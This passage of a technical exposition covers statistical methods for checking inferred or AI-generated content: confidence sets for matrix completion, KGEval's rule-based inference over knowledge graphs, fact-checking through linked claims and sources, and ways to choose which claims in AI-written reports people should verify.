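Random checks beat LURE on both image datasets, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. One of those datasets was CIFAR-100, where targeting had halved the number of labels needed in the 2021 experiment, which used a different model and surrogate. The savings from targeting therefore depend on the surrogate as well as the data.

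Another method, Active Surrogate Estimators, uses the surrogate to estimate every item's loss. It sometimes performed best with very few labels, but its estimate is biased because it includes the surrogate's errors. Berrada and colleagues (2025) applied LURE to large language models and estimated its uncertainty by resampling the weighted losses. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues point out that those losses depend on one another, so the resulting intervals have no guarantee.

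### Error bounds that need repeated readings

Judging the error of an inferred table is harder when the checks are noisy, since a reading can differ from an inferred entry even if the entry is right. Suppose an inferred entry is 4, its true value is 5, and each reading is off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The reading is then 4 or 6, and its squared difference from 4 averages 2. The entry's squared error accounts for 1 of this, and the noise variance for the other 1. A checker who knows the noise variance can subtract it from the average.

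A checker who doesn't know the noise variance can read the cell twice and multiply the two readings' differences from the inferred value. The product is 4 if both readings are 6 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1, which is the squared error without the noise variance. This works only if the errors in the two readings are independent.

*Adaptive confidence sets for matrix completion* (Carpentier, Klopp and colleagues, 2016) uses such pairs to build a confidence set, a set of tables that should contain the true one. The set is *honest* if it contains the true table with at least the stated probability, whatever that table is. It is *adaptive* if it is about as small as the true rank allows, even though the checker doesn't know the rank.

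They assume that the noise in each reading is independent, averages zero, has the same variance everywhere and never exceeds a known size. The result then depends on whether the checker knows that variance:

- If the checker knows the noise variance, honest and adaptive sets exist whether or not any cell is read twice.
- If the checker knows only an upper limit on it, such sets exist when cells are drawn at random with replacement, so that some come up twice. They don't exist in general when each cell is read at most once.

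Their impossibility proof compares two possible tables, using readings that are all +1 or −1. The first table is all zeros, with noise of variance 1. The second has entries of +0.3 and −0.3, with noise of variance 0.91, and a reading is +1 65% of the time for a +0.3 entry and 35% of the time for a −0.3 entry. If the pattern of signs is complicated enough and the readings are sparse, single readings can't distinguish the tables. Two readings of the same cell agree 50% of the time in the first table and 54.5% of the time in the second, so enough pairs can distinguish them.

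When the variance is known and no readings are repeated, the 2016 paper proves only that a suitable confidence set exists. *Constructing confidence sets for the matrix completion problem* (Carpentier, Klopp and Löffler, 2017) gives a practical way to build one.

The guaranteed bounds are loose for tables of moderate size. Suppose the entries of a 500 × 500 table and the noise both lie between −1 and 1, and the checker takes 50,000 random readings, using half to infer the table and half to judge the result. About 1,200 cells come up twice in the second half. At 95% confidence, the margin added to the estimated mean squared error is about 0.65, so even for a perfectly inferred table, the checker could end up certifying only that the root mean square error is at most about 0.8.

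### Sharing checks among several tables

Locatelli, Carpentier and Valko (2019), in *Active multiple matrix completion with adaptive confidence sets*, use these bounds to decide where to send checks. Their checker has several tables of unknown rank and one budget. It chooses which table to read from next, but the cell within that table is drawn at random, with repeats allowed. Their algorithm, MALocate, works as follows:

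1. Take a starting sample from each table. Infer the table from half of it, and use the cells read twice in the other half to compute an upper bound on the mean squared error.
2. Choose the table with the highest value of d² B T^(−1/p), where d is its number of rows and columns, B is the current bound and T is the number of readings so far.
3. Double the number of readings from that table, infer it again from the new sample, and compute a new bound. Keep the new version only if its bound is no higher than the old one.
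4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

The checker chooses p to suit their aim. To make the worst table as accurate as possible, they set p to infinity and check the table with the largest bound on its total squared error. To reduce the sum of the errors, they set p to 1 and check the table with the largest bound per reading already taken.

One experiment uses ten 200 × 200 tables, nine of rank 10 and one of rank 40. According to the theory, the rank-40 table should get 40/130, or 31%, of the readings to minimize the worst table's error, and 18% to minimize the sum of the errors. An equal split gives it 10%. Compared with an equal split, the first allocation lowers the bound on the worst table's error by a factor of about three, but the second lowers the bound on the sum by only 7%. Targeting therefore helps mainly when the checker cares about the worst case.

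For the worst-table aim, Locatelli and colleagues prove that no strategy, even one given the ranks, can beat MALocate's guarantee by more than constant and logarithmic factors. In simulations with that aim, MALocate did only slightly worse than a rule given the true errors. The simulations don't directly test the guarantee, because they used a different completion method from the one in the proof and reused earlier readings.

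### Errors that the structure hides

To bound the error, the checker has to verify some entries that it would otherwise infer. Suppose the checker assumes that a 3 × 5 table has rank 1, and reads the first row and the first column. Those seven checks determine the other eight entries, but none of the seven can be inferred from the others, so they can't show whether one of the eight breaks the pattern. Rules that choose checks by uncertainty don't help either, because the assumed structure gives every inferred entry a variance of zero.

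One extra check, drawn at random from the eight inferred entries, finds the exception with probability 1/8. Four extra checks find it half the time, and only checking all eight is certain to find it.

In a large table, random checks can't rule out every error, but they can limit how common errors are. If a share p of the entries is wrong, n independent random checks all come back correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

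p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 random checks with no errors, the checker can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of the entries are wrong. Getting the limit down to 1% takes about 300 checks. With only ten checks, the exact limit is 26%. In the example with 1,000 claims, if all ten low-risk checks had come back correct, up to 233 low-risk claims could still have been wrong.

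The limit applies only to the group the checker sampled at random. A hundred correct answers to targeted checks give very little information about the remaining entries.

### Reserving some checks for random sampling

A checker who wants to find errors and also estimate how common they are can choose some of the checked claims at random. The table below shows the expected results of 100 checks on the 1,000 claims if 10% of low-risk claims and 50% of high-risk claims are wrong. The last column is the standard deviation of the estimated overall error rate.

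| Low-risk checks | High-risk checks | Wrong claims found, on average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | no valid estimate |
| 10 | 90 | 46 | 8.5 points |
| 45 | 55 | 32 | 4.0 points |
| 90 | 10 | 14 | 3.1 points |

The third row shows roughly what happens if the checker draws half of the checks at random from the whole document and uses the other half on high-risk claims. This finds more than twice as many errors as checking entirely at random, and the estimate of overall accuracy is only a little less precise.

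Random checks also show whether the risk labels predict errors. If low-risk claims are wrong as often as high-risk ones, the checker can stop targeting the two groups differently. The same checks can test whether a model's posterior variances match its actual errors, or whether a table has the assumed rank.

The best share of checks to choose uniformly at random depends on how reliable the risk scores are and on how much the checker values finding errors over measuring them. Zrnic and Candès use one half by default when they update the model during sampling, and tune the share on past data when they have some. Random checks are a poor way to find a rare error, even when they make up a large share of the total. If one of 1,000 inferred entries is wrong, 50 random checks will miss it 95% of the time.

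## Checking facts that can be inferred from one another

The 1,000 claims in the last section were unrelated, so checking one gave no information about the others. Real claims often imply one another. If Joe Louis Arena is the home stadium of the Red Wings, then it is a stadium and the Red Wings are a sports team. A checker who knows implications like these can settle several claims with one look-up, much as a few entries can determine the rest of a low-rank table.

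### Eight claims and six rules

Suppose a profile of a runner, Marta, makes these claims:

- A: She won the 2019 Lisbon marathon.
- B: She finished the 2019 Lisbon marathon.
- C: She has finished a marathon.
- D: She was in Portugal in 2019.
- E: She gave a talk in Porto in 2019.
- F: She worked for a company in Coimbra in 2019.
- G: Her brother won the 2018 Oslo marathon.
- H: Her brother was in Norway in 2018.

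The checker uses six rules: A implies B, B implies C, B implies D, E implies D, F implies D, and G implies H. If the first claim in a rule is true, so is the second, and if the second is false, so is the first. If the second is true, the first may be true or false, since Marta could have been in Portugal on holiday.

The table counts the claims that each check settles, including the checked claim itself.

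| Check | Settled if true | Settled if false |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 5 |
| E | 2 | 1 |
| F | 2 | 1 |
| G | 2 | 1 |
| H | 1 | 2 |

A is the best claim to check if it turns out to be true, because it is the most specific claim in its chain. D is the best claim to check if it turns out to be false, because four other claims depend on it. The checker must choose before seeing the verdict, so the choice depends on which verdict is likely.

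Checking A settles 1 + 3p claims on average, where p is the chance that A is true. Checking D settles 1 + 4(1 − p), where p is the chance that D is true. D is always at least as likely to be true as A, because A implies D. If the profile comes from a careful writer, and A is 80% likely to be true and D 95%, checking A settles 3.4 claims on average and checking D settles 1.2. If the writer is careless, and the chances are 10% and 50%, checking A settles 1.3 and checking D settles 3.

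### KGEval

A *knowledge graph* stores facts as triples, each made of an entity, a relation and another entity or category, such as (Red Wings, home city, Detroit). Programs that build large knowledge graphs from web text make many mistakes. *KGEval* (Ojha and Talukdar, 2017) estimates what share of such a graph is correct by asking people to judge a few facts and inferring whether the rest are correct.

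Their opening example has eight facts, of which two are wrong. A judge first confirms that the arena is the Red Wings' home stadium, which implies that it is a stadium and that they are a sports team. The judge then confirms that their home city is Detroit, which implies that Detroit is a city and, together with the first fact, that the arena is in Detroit. Finally, the judge rejects the claim that the Taj Mahal is a state, so the claim that Detroit is in the state of Taj Mahal is also wrong. These three judgements give the exact accuracy, 75%. Checking three random facts instead gave an average estimate of 66.7% over five trials. Random checks are unbiased, so the shortfall was due to chance.

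The full procedure is as follows:

1. Ask people to judge 50 facts drawn at random.
2. For each remaining fact on a shortlist, count how many facts would be settled if someone judged it.
3. Send the fact with the highest count to a judge, and apply the rules to the verdict.
4. Average all the verdicts so far, both given and inferred. Stop when this average has barely changed over the last ten rounds, or when every fact is settled.

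The count in step 2 is the one in the table above, but Ojha and Talukdar do not specify which verdict to assume. In a graph that is over 90% correct, "true" is usually the right assumption.

The rules have weights, and the inference is softer than in Marta's profile. Every fact gets a truth value between 0 and 1. If facts x and y together imply w, the program adds a penalty of

(max{0, x + y − 1 − w})².

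The penalty is 1 if x and y are fully true and w is fully false, and 0 if w is true. The program searches for the truth values that minimize the weighted sum of penalties. A fact counts as settled once its score for true or for false reaches 0.8.

Ojha and Talukdar argue that the number of settled facts is submodular, which would give the greedy choice in step 3 the usual 63% guarantee. Their proof assumes that any two facts sharing a rule tend to have the same verdict, but this doesn't hold for a rule with two premises. For example, knowing both a team's stadium and its home city settles which city the stadium is in, but knowing only one of them doesn't. If no other rule applies, the first check settles one fact and the second settles two, so returns increase and the number of settled facts isn't submodular.

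### How much the choice of facts saved

Ojha and Talukdar tested KGEval on 1,860 sports facts from NELL, 91.3% of them correct, and 1,386 facts from Yago2, 99.2% correct. They paid crowd workers to judge every fact so they could compare each estimate with the accuracy of the full set.

| Method | NELL: error in points | NELL: judgements | Yago2: error in points | Yago2: judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
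| Random facts, no inference | 1.3 | 623 | 0.3 | 513 |
| Most connected facts first, no inference | 2.9 | 1,370 | 0.5 | 550 |
| Verdicts spread to neighbours only | 0.8 | 232 | 0.7 | 649 |
| KGEval | 0.5 | 140 | 0.1 | 204 |

On the NELL facts, KGEval used fewer than a quarter as many judgements as random checking, and its estimate was closer. Most of the saving, about 455 judgements, came from inference, and choosing the facts well saved another 28. When Ojha and Talukdar kept the inference but chose facts at random, they reached a similar accuracy with about 168 judgements, 1.2 times as many as KGEval.

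The number of judgements depends on when each estimate stopped changing, which isn't the same as when it became accurate. By the usual formula, an estimate from 140 random checks of the NELL facts would have a standard error of 2.3 points, and one from 623 checks would have a standard error of 0.9. The Yago2 results are hard to interpret because guessing that every fact was right would be off by only 0.8 points.

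Checking the most connected facts first did worst on NELL. Facts that take part in many rules tend to be correct, so this method overestimated the accuracy of the graph. How much KGEval reduced the number of judgements depended on having good rules. It needed 259 judgements without the rules that have three premises, and 335 without those that have two or three.

### Linking claims through their sources

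Logical rules are unavailable for many claims on the web, such as the claim that eating turkey makes people drowsy. Nguyen, Weidlich and colleagues (2019), in *User Guidance for Efficient Fact Checking*, link claims through the documents that make them and the sources that publish those documents. Their probabilistic model uses features of each source, such as how many other sites link to it, and the language of each document. If a person confirms a claim, the model treats its sources as more trustworthy and their other claims as more likely to be true. It also treats a source as more trustworthy if its documents deny a false claim.

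After each verdict, the program draws many random true-or-false assignments for all the claims, in proportion to their probability under the model. A claim's probability is the share of these samples in which it is true. The program then picks the next claim by information gain, weighting the two possible verdicts by their probability, as in the averages for Marta's profile. A second rule picks the claim whose verdict should most reduce uncertainty about which sources are trustworthy. The program chooses between the two rules at random, using the second more often when its own guesses or many of the sources look unreliable.

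Nguyen and colleagues tested this on three collections, using the known answers in place of a person's judgments. The largest has 4,856 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had already judged, with 80,421 documents from 23,260 sources. Their mixed rule labelled more than 90% of these claims correctly after 31% had been checked. Random choice, uncertainty sampling and each of the two rules alone needed at least 67% to reach that accuracy.

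The 90% includes the claims that the person checked, which are correct by construction, so all the errors are among the other 69%. Up to one in seven of those labels could be wrong. That may be good enough for a rough database, but not for a reader who relies on one particular inferred claim.

Checking time varied widely too. In a trial with 50 claims from each collection, three computer scientists took about 4.5 minutes per claim on Wikipedia hoaxes and 26 minutes on drug side effects. *Scrutinizer* (Karagiannis, Saeed and colleagues, 2020) helps fact checkers at the International Energy Agency turn claims about data into database queries. It orders the claims by how long each should take to check and by how much its verdict would improve the program that suggests the queries.

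### When a check repairs only part of a fact

A check that affects many facts is not always the most useful for correcting a graph. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, study graphs that language models extract from documents. A fact can be wrong in either entity or in the relation between them. Correcting an entity carries over to every fact that uses it, so it seems sensible to rank entities by their chance of error times the number of facts they appear in.

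In one example, two entities each appear in one fact. The first is wrong with probability 0.6, but whenever it is wrong, the relation in that fact is wrong too. The second is wrong with probability 0.4, and nothing else in its fact is ever wrong. The ranking puts the first entity on top, although correcting it never makes its fact true. Correcting the second repairs 0.4 facts on average.

Errors like the first kind made up 28 to 29% of the wrong facts in their two graphs that linked entities across documents. They compared review plans on 500 test documents, with Qwen3.5-27B as the extractor and each plan limited to 20% of the effort of reviewing every fact. Reviewing single facts left 4,057 errors. Adding entity reviews ranked by reach did worse, leaving 4,251, while choosing entity reviews by their chance of completing a repair left 3,987. The pattern was the same with GPT-4.1 as extractor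 and on a second set of 500 documents. All the reviews were simulated, with reviewers who always corrected the error.

The same experiments show that a trained error score can leave little room for improvement when errors are common. In the development data for the Qwen graph, 58% of the facts were wrong. The score chose 869 facts to review, and the reviews found 859 errors, so no other choice of that many facts could have found more than 10 additional errors. Random choice would have found about 504.

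### Wrong rules

A wrong rule produces wrong verdicts even when the checks are correct. In Marta's profile, F implies D only if people work where their employer is. Suppose she worked remotely and never went to Portugal. A judge who rejects D then also rejects A, B, E and F by inference, and is wrong about F. A judge who confirms F wrongly infers that D is true. The mistake shows up only if somebody checks both claims and finds that the verdicts contradict the rule.

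KGEval's example depends on the rule that if a stadium is a team's home ground and the team's home city is Detroit, the stadium is in Detroit. The same reasoning fails for the Dallas Cowboys, whose stadium is in Arlington. If a graph placed that stadium in Dallas, the entry would be inferred to be correct, and the estimate of the graph's accuracy would be too high.

KGEval's rules can confirm errors systematically because algorithms learned the longer ones from the graphs themselves. If the program that built a graph often filled in a stadium's city by copying the team's, a rule that infers one city from the other would fit the graph very well and confirm the copied errors. Ojha and Talukdar note that their inference can learn how much weight to give each rule, so the rules don't all have to be exactly right. But it learns those weights partly from the 50 random judgements, which may not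 include a case where a rule fails.

In the 2016 preprint of *KGEval*, Ojha and Talukdar also use the random judgements to correct the inferred scores of all the facts. Suppose 90% of the 50 facts are correct but 96% look correct after the first round of inference. The program multiplies each fact's score for "true" by 90/96 and its score for "false" by 10/4, then rescales the two so they add up to 1. A fact with a score of 0.9 for "true" drops to 0.77, below the 0.8 it needs to count as settled. The program makes this correction only once, before it starts choosing facts.

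An inference also becomes less certain as its chain of rules gets longer, as measurement error grows with distance from an anchor. If each rule holds 95% of the time and exceptions are independent, the chance that every rule holds is 77% for a chain of five and 60% for a chain of ten.

### Mistaken verdicts

A mistake by the judge can cause further mistakes through the same inferences. If Marta was in Portugal but the judge wrongly rejects D, the checker may reject four more true claims. If the judge wrongly confirms A when she finished second, only the verdict on A is wrong, because B, C and D are still true. The claims whose rejection settles the most others therefore cause the most errors when they are wrongly rejected.

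The obvious precaution is to ask more people about the claims whose verdicts settle the most other facts, and take the majority verdict. Ojha and Talukdar propose this, with the number of judges proportional to the number of facts a verdict settles, but they did not build it into KGEval.

Crowd workers' mistakes also limit how precisely anyone can measure KGEval's error. On 100 random facts, their labels had a 93% correlation with experts' labels. If this means that seven of the 100 labels differed, the NELL sample, where 8.7% of facts were wrong, could contain nearly as many labelling errors as wrong facts. A KGEval estimate within 0.5 points of the accuracy based on the workers' labels could therefore be more than 0.5 points from the true accuracy.

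Nguyen and colleagues look for mistakes by leaving out one verdict at a time. The program infers that verdict from the others, and if the result differs from the person's verdict, it asks the person again. To test this, they planted random mistakes in the Snopes verdicts. The program caught all of them when 15% of the verdicts were wrong and 79% when 30% were. In the trial with real people, crowd workers were wrong on 12 to 17% of the claims and the computer scientists on 1 to 6%. However, the planted mistakes were independent. If a person is misled in the same way about several linked claims, the remaining wrong verdicts will support the one left out.

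### False claims that support one another

Suppose that Marta has no brother, so G and H are false, and that the other six of the eight claims are true. G and H agree with each other, and no rule connects them to the rest of the profile. A checker who confirms A settles four claims, all true. Confirming E and F brings the total to six settled claims, all true. If the checker averages the settled claims, as KGEval does, the estimate is 100% after every check and looks stable, although the true figure is 75%.

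A checker who chooses claims by how many each would settle reaches small groups late, and in a large graph may run out of checks before reaching them. Three random checks of the profile would miss both claims about the brother 36% of the time, and each further random check makes a miss less likely.

The KGEval experiments could not show this problem because the 1,860 NELL facts they used, from a larger set of 23,422, all take part in the best rules. Facts that no rule covers could have quite different accuracy, especially since well-connected facts tend to be correct.

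Linking claims through their sources has a similar weakness. Several websites that copy one another's false claims can look trustworthy because their claims agree. Rejecting one of those claims would count against all the sites, but the checker must first pick one of them to check.

The problem is worse in graphs that contain no checked facts. *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (2024) describes a way to score claims in a language model's answer without looking anything up. The method collects several answers to the same question and links each claim to the answers that support it. The simplest score counts a claim's links, so a claim that every answer supports is rated more certain than one that appears in a single answer. Other scores also use a claim's position in the graph. *SeSE* (2025) bases its score on random walks between answers and claims, and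 the most uncertain claims often lie at the edge of the graph.

These scores measure how consistently the model makes a claim. A false claim that the model repeats in every answer will have the most links and look the most certain, so a checker who uses the scores to pick uncertain claims would leave it unchecked.

### Sampling facts at random or in groups

Checking a random sample of facts requires no inference, so wrong rules and isolated groups cause no problems, and a mistaken verdict affects only one fact. Random sampling also gives a margin of error. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) recommends a confidence interval for any estimated error rate. It warns that most intervals assume a binomial distribution, which does not quite fit facts drawn without replacement, and that exact intervals are wider than necessary. KGEval's estimate has no such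 interval because the facts it settles are not a random sample.

Links between facts can still reduce the time random sampling takes. Suppose a judge needs five minutes to identify an entity, such as a person or place, and then one minute to check each fact about it. In ten hours, the judge can check one fact about each of 100 entities, or five facts about each of 60 entities, 300 in total. Facts about the same entity tend to be right or wrong together, so these 300 give less information than 300 unrelated facts. If the correctness of facts about the same entity has a correlation of ρ, the 300 give as much information as 300/(1 + 4ρ) independent facts. That is about 167 at a correlation of 0.2, and 100 at 0.5, where checking five facts per entity no longer has an advantage.

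*Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) describes the usual designs. The checker picks groups of facts at random, either with equal chances or in proportion to their size, and both designs can give unbiased estimates. Suppose one entity has 90 facts, all correct, and another has 10, half of them correct. The overall accuracy is 95%. If the checker picks groups in proportion to size, the group accuracies will on average be 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%. If the checker picks groups with equal chances, they will average 75%, so that design needs a correction for size. A third design also picks groups by size but limits the number of facts checked in each, since checking more than a few facts in a large group adds little information.

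An automatic judge would remove most of the cost, but test scores for such judges are easy to misread. *Schema-Aware Planning and Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Reliable Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (2026) tests one on sets of 500 true facts and 500 false ones, and warns that its scores are not estimates of how common errors are in a real graph. In a graph like the NELL sample, a judge that is right 90% of the time on both true and false facts would flag 17% of the facts as wrong. That is about twice the share that are actually wrong, and more than half of the flagged facts would be correct.

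Random checks can correct an accuracy estimate based on verdicts from an automatic judge or verdicts inferred by rules. The method is the one Zrnic and Candès use, with the inferred verdicts as predictions. Suppose the inferred verdicts give a graph an accuracy of 96%. Checking 100 random facts then shows that five marked true are false and one marked false is true. The corrected estimate is 96 − (5 − 1) = 92%, with a standard error of 2.4 points.

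A hundred random checks without any inference would give a standard error of 2.7 points, so the rules hardly helped here. The verdicts inferred from them were wrong 6% of the time, almost as often as the facts themselves. If only 1% of those verdicts had been wrong, the standard error would have been 1 point, and it would take about seven times as many random checks to match that without inference.

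## Choosing which AI claims people should check

Someone reviewing an AI-written report rarely has rules that link its claims as neatly as those in Marta's profile. They have a long list of claims and time to check a few. The methods described so far still suggest four habits:

- Check the claims on which many others rest.
- Look closely at anything that does not fit the claims already verified.
- Use a first share of the checks to learn where the errors lie.
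- Choose some of the checks at random.

Each habit relies on an assumption about AI output, and some of these assumptions have much better evidence than others. The checker also has to decide how many checks are enough.

### What a pass is worth

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, ask how far to trust a whole document after a few random checks have found no errors. Suppose f of the document's n claims are false and the checker verifies b of them. There are C(n, b) ways to choose b claims, and C(n − f, b) of these avoid every false one. The document therefore passes with probability

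q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b).

Let p be the probability, before any checks, that the document has no false claims. Such a document always passes, so by Bayes' rule the probability that a passed document is free of false claims is

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

The table assumes that half of all documents are clean and the other half contain exactly two false claims.

| Claims in the document | Confidence after 5 checks | Checks for 80% confidence | Checks for 90% confidence |
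|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 64% | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 57% | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 53% | 40 | 53 |

Reaching 80% confidence requires checking half of the document's claims, and 90% requires checking about two-thirds. Bańka and Chudziak also give an approximation for long documents, b ≈ (n/f) ln(1/q), but it works only when the checks cover a small share of the claims. For 90% confidence in the 80-claim document, it gives 88 checks, which is more than the number of claims.

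How sure a checker should be before accepting a document depends on how much a bad one loses compared with what a good one gains. If accepting a bad document loses four times as much as accepting a good one gains, the checker should accept only documents that are more than 80% likely to be good. If it loses nine times as much, the threshold is 90%.

Ruling out any false claim in a document takes more checks the longer the document is, but showing that only a small share of its claims are wrong takes about the same number of random checks at any length. Confidence also depends on how likely the document was to be free of false claims before checking. If 90% of documents from a source have no false claims, five passed checks in an 80-claim document raise confidence that it has none only from 90% to 91%.

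To test the model, Bańka and Chudziak built documents from FEVEROUS and FEVER, two public collections of claims labeled by whether evidence supports them. For each setting, they built 1,000 clean and 1,000 unreliable documents and simulated 20 audits of each document. When audits checked five claims and the unreliable FEVEROUS documents each contained two false ones, 22% of those documents passed at 10 claims and 88% at 80. When a fifth of the claims in unreliable documents were false at every length, confidence that a passing document was clean fell only from 82% at 10 claims to 76% at 80.

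These results match the formula, but that was almost certain because the simulated checker used the collections' own labels, so it never made a mistake and the wording of the claims had no effect. The tests don't show how errors are spread through documents that language models write.

Real checkers also miss errors. If a checker recognises a false claim only half the time, a document with two false claims passes a check of all 80 claims one time in four, and a pass gives at most 80% confidence. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) shows how this gets worse when a system generates candidate findings, keeps the ones that pass and retrains on them. Suppose the checker passes every true finding and 2% of false ones. If 10% of the candidates are true, 85% of the accepted ones are true. Once the easy findings run out and only 1% of the candidates are new and true, that share drops to 34%.

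### Screening many claims to check a few

An easy-to-compute score that helps locate false claims can reduce the number of checks needed. Suppose the score identifies a group of 20 claims that contains both false claims in the 80-claim document. Ten random checks within that group then give 81% confidence, which would otherwise take 40 checks. If the score is right only half the time, and otherwise both false claims are among the other 60, the same ten checks give 62%, compared with 57% for ten random checks across the whole document.

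Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derives limits on what such screening can achieve. A reader glances at K items and can verify only B of them. A share p of the items is worth verifying, and the glance provides J bits of information about whether a given item is one of them. However the reader uses the glances, the share of verified items that turn out to be worthwhile is at most

p + √( (ln 2 / 2) × JK/B ).

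The same limit holds if the claims worth verifying are the false ones. The limit rises with the square root of K/B, so even a weak score might help a lot if the reader screens enough claims.

That depends on how the scores are distributed. If 5% of claims are false, and a claim scoring one standard deviation above average has about 19% higher odds of being false, then J = 0.001 bits. The last column uses You's approximation for weak, normally distributed scores.

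| Claims screened per claim checked | Limit on the share of checks that find an error | Share with normally distributed scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 24% | 7.2% |
| 1,000 | 64% | 7.7% |

With scores like these, screening a hundred times as many claims hardly improves the selection. Screening that many is worthwhile only when a few claims get extreme scores, which might happen with a citation to a paper that no catalogue lists. Lei You suggests a test: if doubling the number of screened items doesn't noticeably improve the best few, more screening is unlikely to help. The analysis assumes that nobody writes items to score well.

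### Claims on which others rest

The first habit depends on the links between claims being real and visible to the checker. KGEval had explicit rules, but the closest equivalent in AI output is step-by-step reasoning, where each step uses the earlier ones.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label the steps of mathematical solutions written by a version of GPT-4. They used labels only up to the first wrong step. If step 3 of a ten-step solution is wrong, the checker can stop there because the solution has already failed; otherwise, step 4 still needs a check.

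Most prose has the same limitation. Suppose an AI-written report says a company's revenue grew 25%, from 32 million in 2024 to 40 million in 2025, because of a new product. Checking the two revenue figures is enough to verify the growth rate but not the explanation. If the 2025 figure is wrong, the growth rate is probably wrong too, and there may be no growth to explain. As in Marta's profile, checking a basic claim can undermine much more than it can confirm.

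Central claims may also be the ones least likely to be wrong, as well-connected facts were in KGEval's data. Nobody has shown whether this holds for reports by language models. Most of the experiments on AI output below can't test this because they treat answers as separate items.

### Material that does not fit

The second habit assumes that errors conflict with something the checker has already verified. This assumption suited Lightman and colleagues unusually well, because an answer key showed which solutions ended with the wrong result. They looked for solutions with wrong final answers that a *reward model*, a program trained to score each step, had rated highly. Each of these contained at least one mistaken high score that a person's labels would correct. The full dataset has 800,000 step labels from 75,000 solutions, and they retrained the reward model several times while collecting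 it.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* tested a way to choose which AI solutions to label. Human labels were too expensive for this test, so the largest reward model labelled the solutions used to train smaller ones. A selector model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of those chosen for labelling, 80% were the most convincing wrong solutions and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. Choosing at random needed about 2.6 times as many labels to reach the same performance. Retraining the selector between rounds was unstable and gave no further gain.

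Few documents come with an answer key, so checkers often look for disagreement among the model's own answers. This misses errors the model makes consistently. *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that kept giving the same wrong answer, "railroad tracks", to one question. Its scores on two measures of agreement among the answers were 0.75 and 1.00, both above the 0.7 threshold for trusting the answer.

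A second model provides a partly independent check. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) orders items for relabelling so that people look last at those on which a generating model and a judging model agree. When people relabel items in random order, the dataset's accuracy rises at a steady rate, and a good order makes it rise faster at first. But if both models make the same error, people still check that item last.

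The source of the second opinion seems to matter. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026), a language model decides from titles and abstracts which studies belong in a medical review. Uncertainty scores from a separately trained classifier improved its decisions across eight drug reviews, but asking the language model to sort its own doubtful cases in a second pass did not work.

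### Likely errors and useful reviews

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, compared several review queues on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims. The researchers had made half of the answers wrong by changing a number, reversing a direction, overstating the scope, adding something unsupported or mismatching the conclusion. The reviewer could look at only 144 answers. The table gives their results, converted to numbers of answers.

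| Order of the queue | Wrong answers reviewed | Of these, correctable from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 72 | 32 |
| Lowest self-confidence first | 75 | 64 |
| Least consistent with the source first | 142 | 43 |
| Highest review value first | 144 | 102 |

Using models' self-confidence to choose which answers to review found barely more wrong answers than choosing at random, while comparing each answer with its source found nearly as many as 144 reviews could find. This supports comparing answers with their sources when the sources are available. However, the wrong answers were made by altering correct ones, so they conflicted with the source by design. The self-confidence result is therefore weak evidence of how sure models are of mistakes they make themselves.

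The last row uses a score for the value of a review,

r × c × h / q,

where r is the estimated risk of error, c is how easily the evidence yields a correction, h is the harm an error would do, and q is the cost of the review. Compared with ranking by risk alone, this queue reviewed about the same number of wrong answers but more than twice as many correctable ones.

It did so by neglecting other errors. In one typical run it reviewed 56 of the 60 changed numbers and none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope. The errors it left unreviewed were more harmful than those left by ranking on risk alone. Park and colleagues set the values of c and h by hand, and raising the ratings behind c by 0.2 erased the advantage. No human reviewer took part, and a rule decided which errors counted as correctable.

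### Learning where the errors lie

The third habit is borrowed from two-phase sampling. It assumes that errors cluster by features of the claims that the checker can see in advance, such as the topic, the type of claim or the model's stated confidence.

A language model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy in absolute terms. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, asked language models to answer multiple-choice questions and state the probability that each answer was right. On questions with images, all eight models were overconfident. The gap between average confidence and accuracy was 10 percentage points for the best-calibrated model and almost 60 for the worst.

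Answers with higher confidence were still right more often, so Choi and colleagues used confidence only to sort answers into groups, then checked a random sample from each group. They simulated this on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 text questions, 80.5% of which it answered correctly. With 200 checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 points when every group got the same number of checks, and 2.46 points when checks were divided in proportion to group size. Equal numbers did worse because most answers were in the high-confidence group, which then got too few checks.

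The usual formula gives an error of about 2.8 points for 200 checks drawn at random from all the answers. Sorting the answers by confidence therefore reduced the error about as much as adding a quarter more checks would have. When the simulated checker knew each group's true accuracy in advance, the error fell only from 2.46 to 2.41 points, so a first phase spent learning the accuracies could have reduced the error by almost nothing.

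Predicting which answers are wrong may help more with finding errors than with counting them. In *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a system answered 100 questions by a vote among four attempts and got 62 right. A small model learned to predict which answers were right from seven easily obtained signals, including how far the attempts agreed. Of the 50 answers it rated most reliable, 47 were right, so the 50 it rated lowest contained 35 of the 38 errors. Checking those lowest-rated answers would find nearly twice as many errors as checking 50 at random.

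The ranking did not help find errors within the lower half. The 25 answers rated least reliable included 16 errors, and the next 25 included 19. The sample is small, and the predictions came from training on labels for the other answers in the same set. A checker starting from scratch would have to obtain those labels first.

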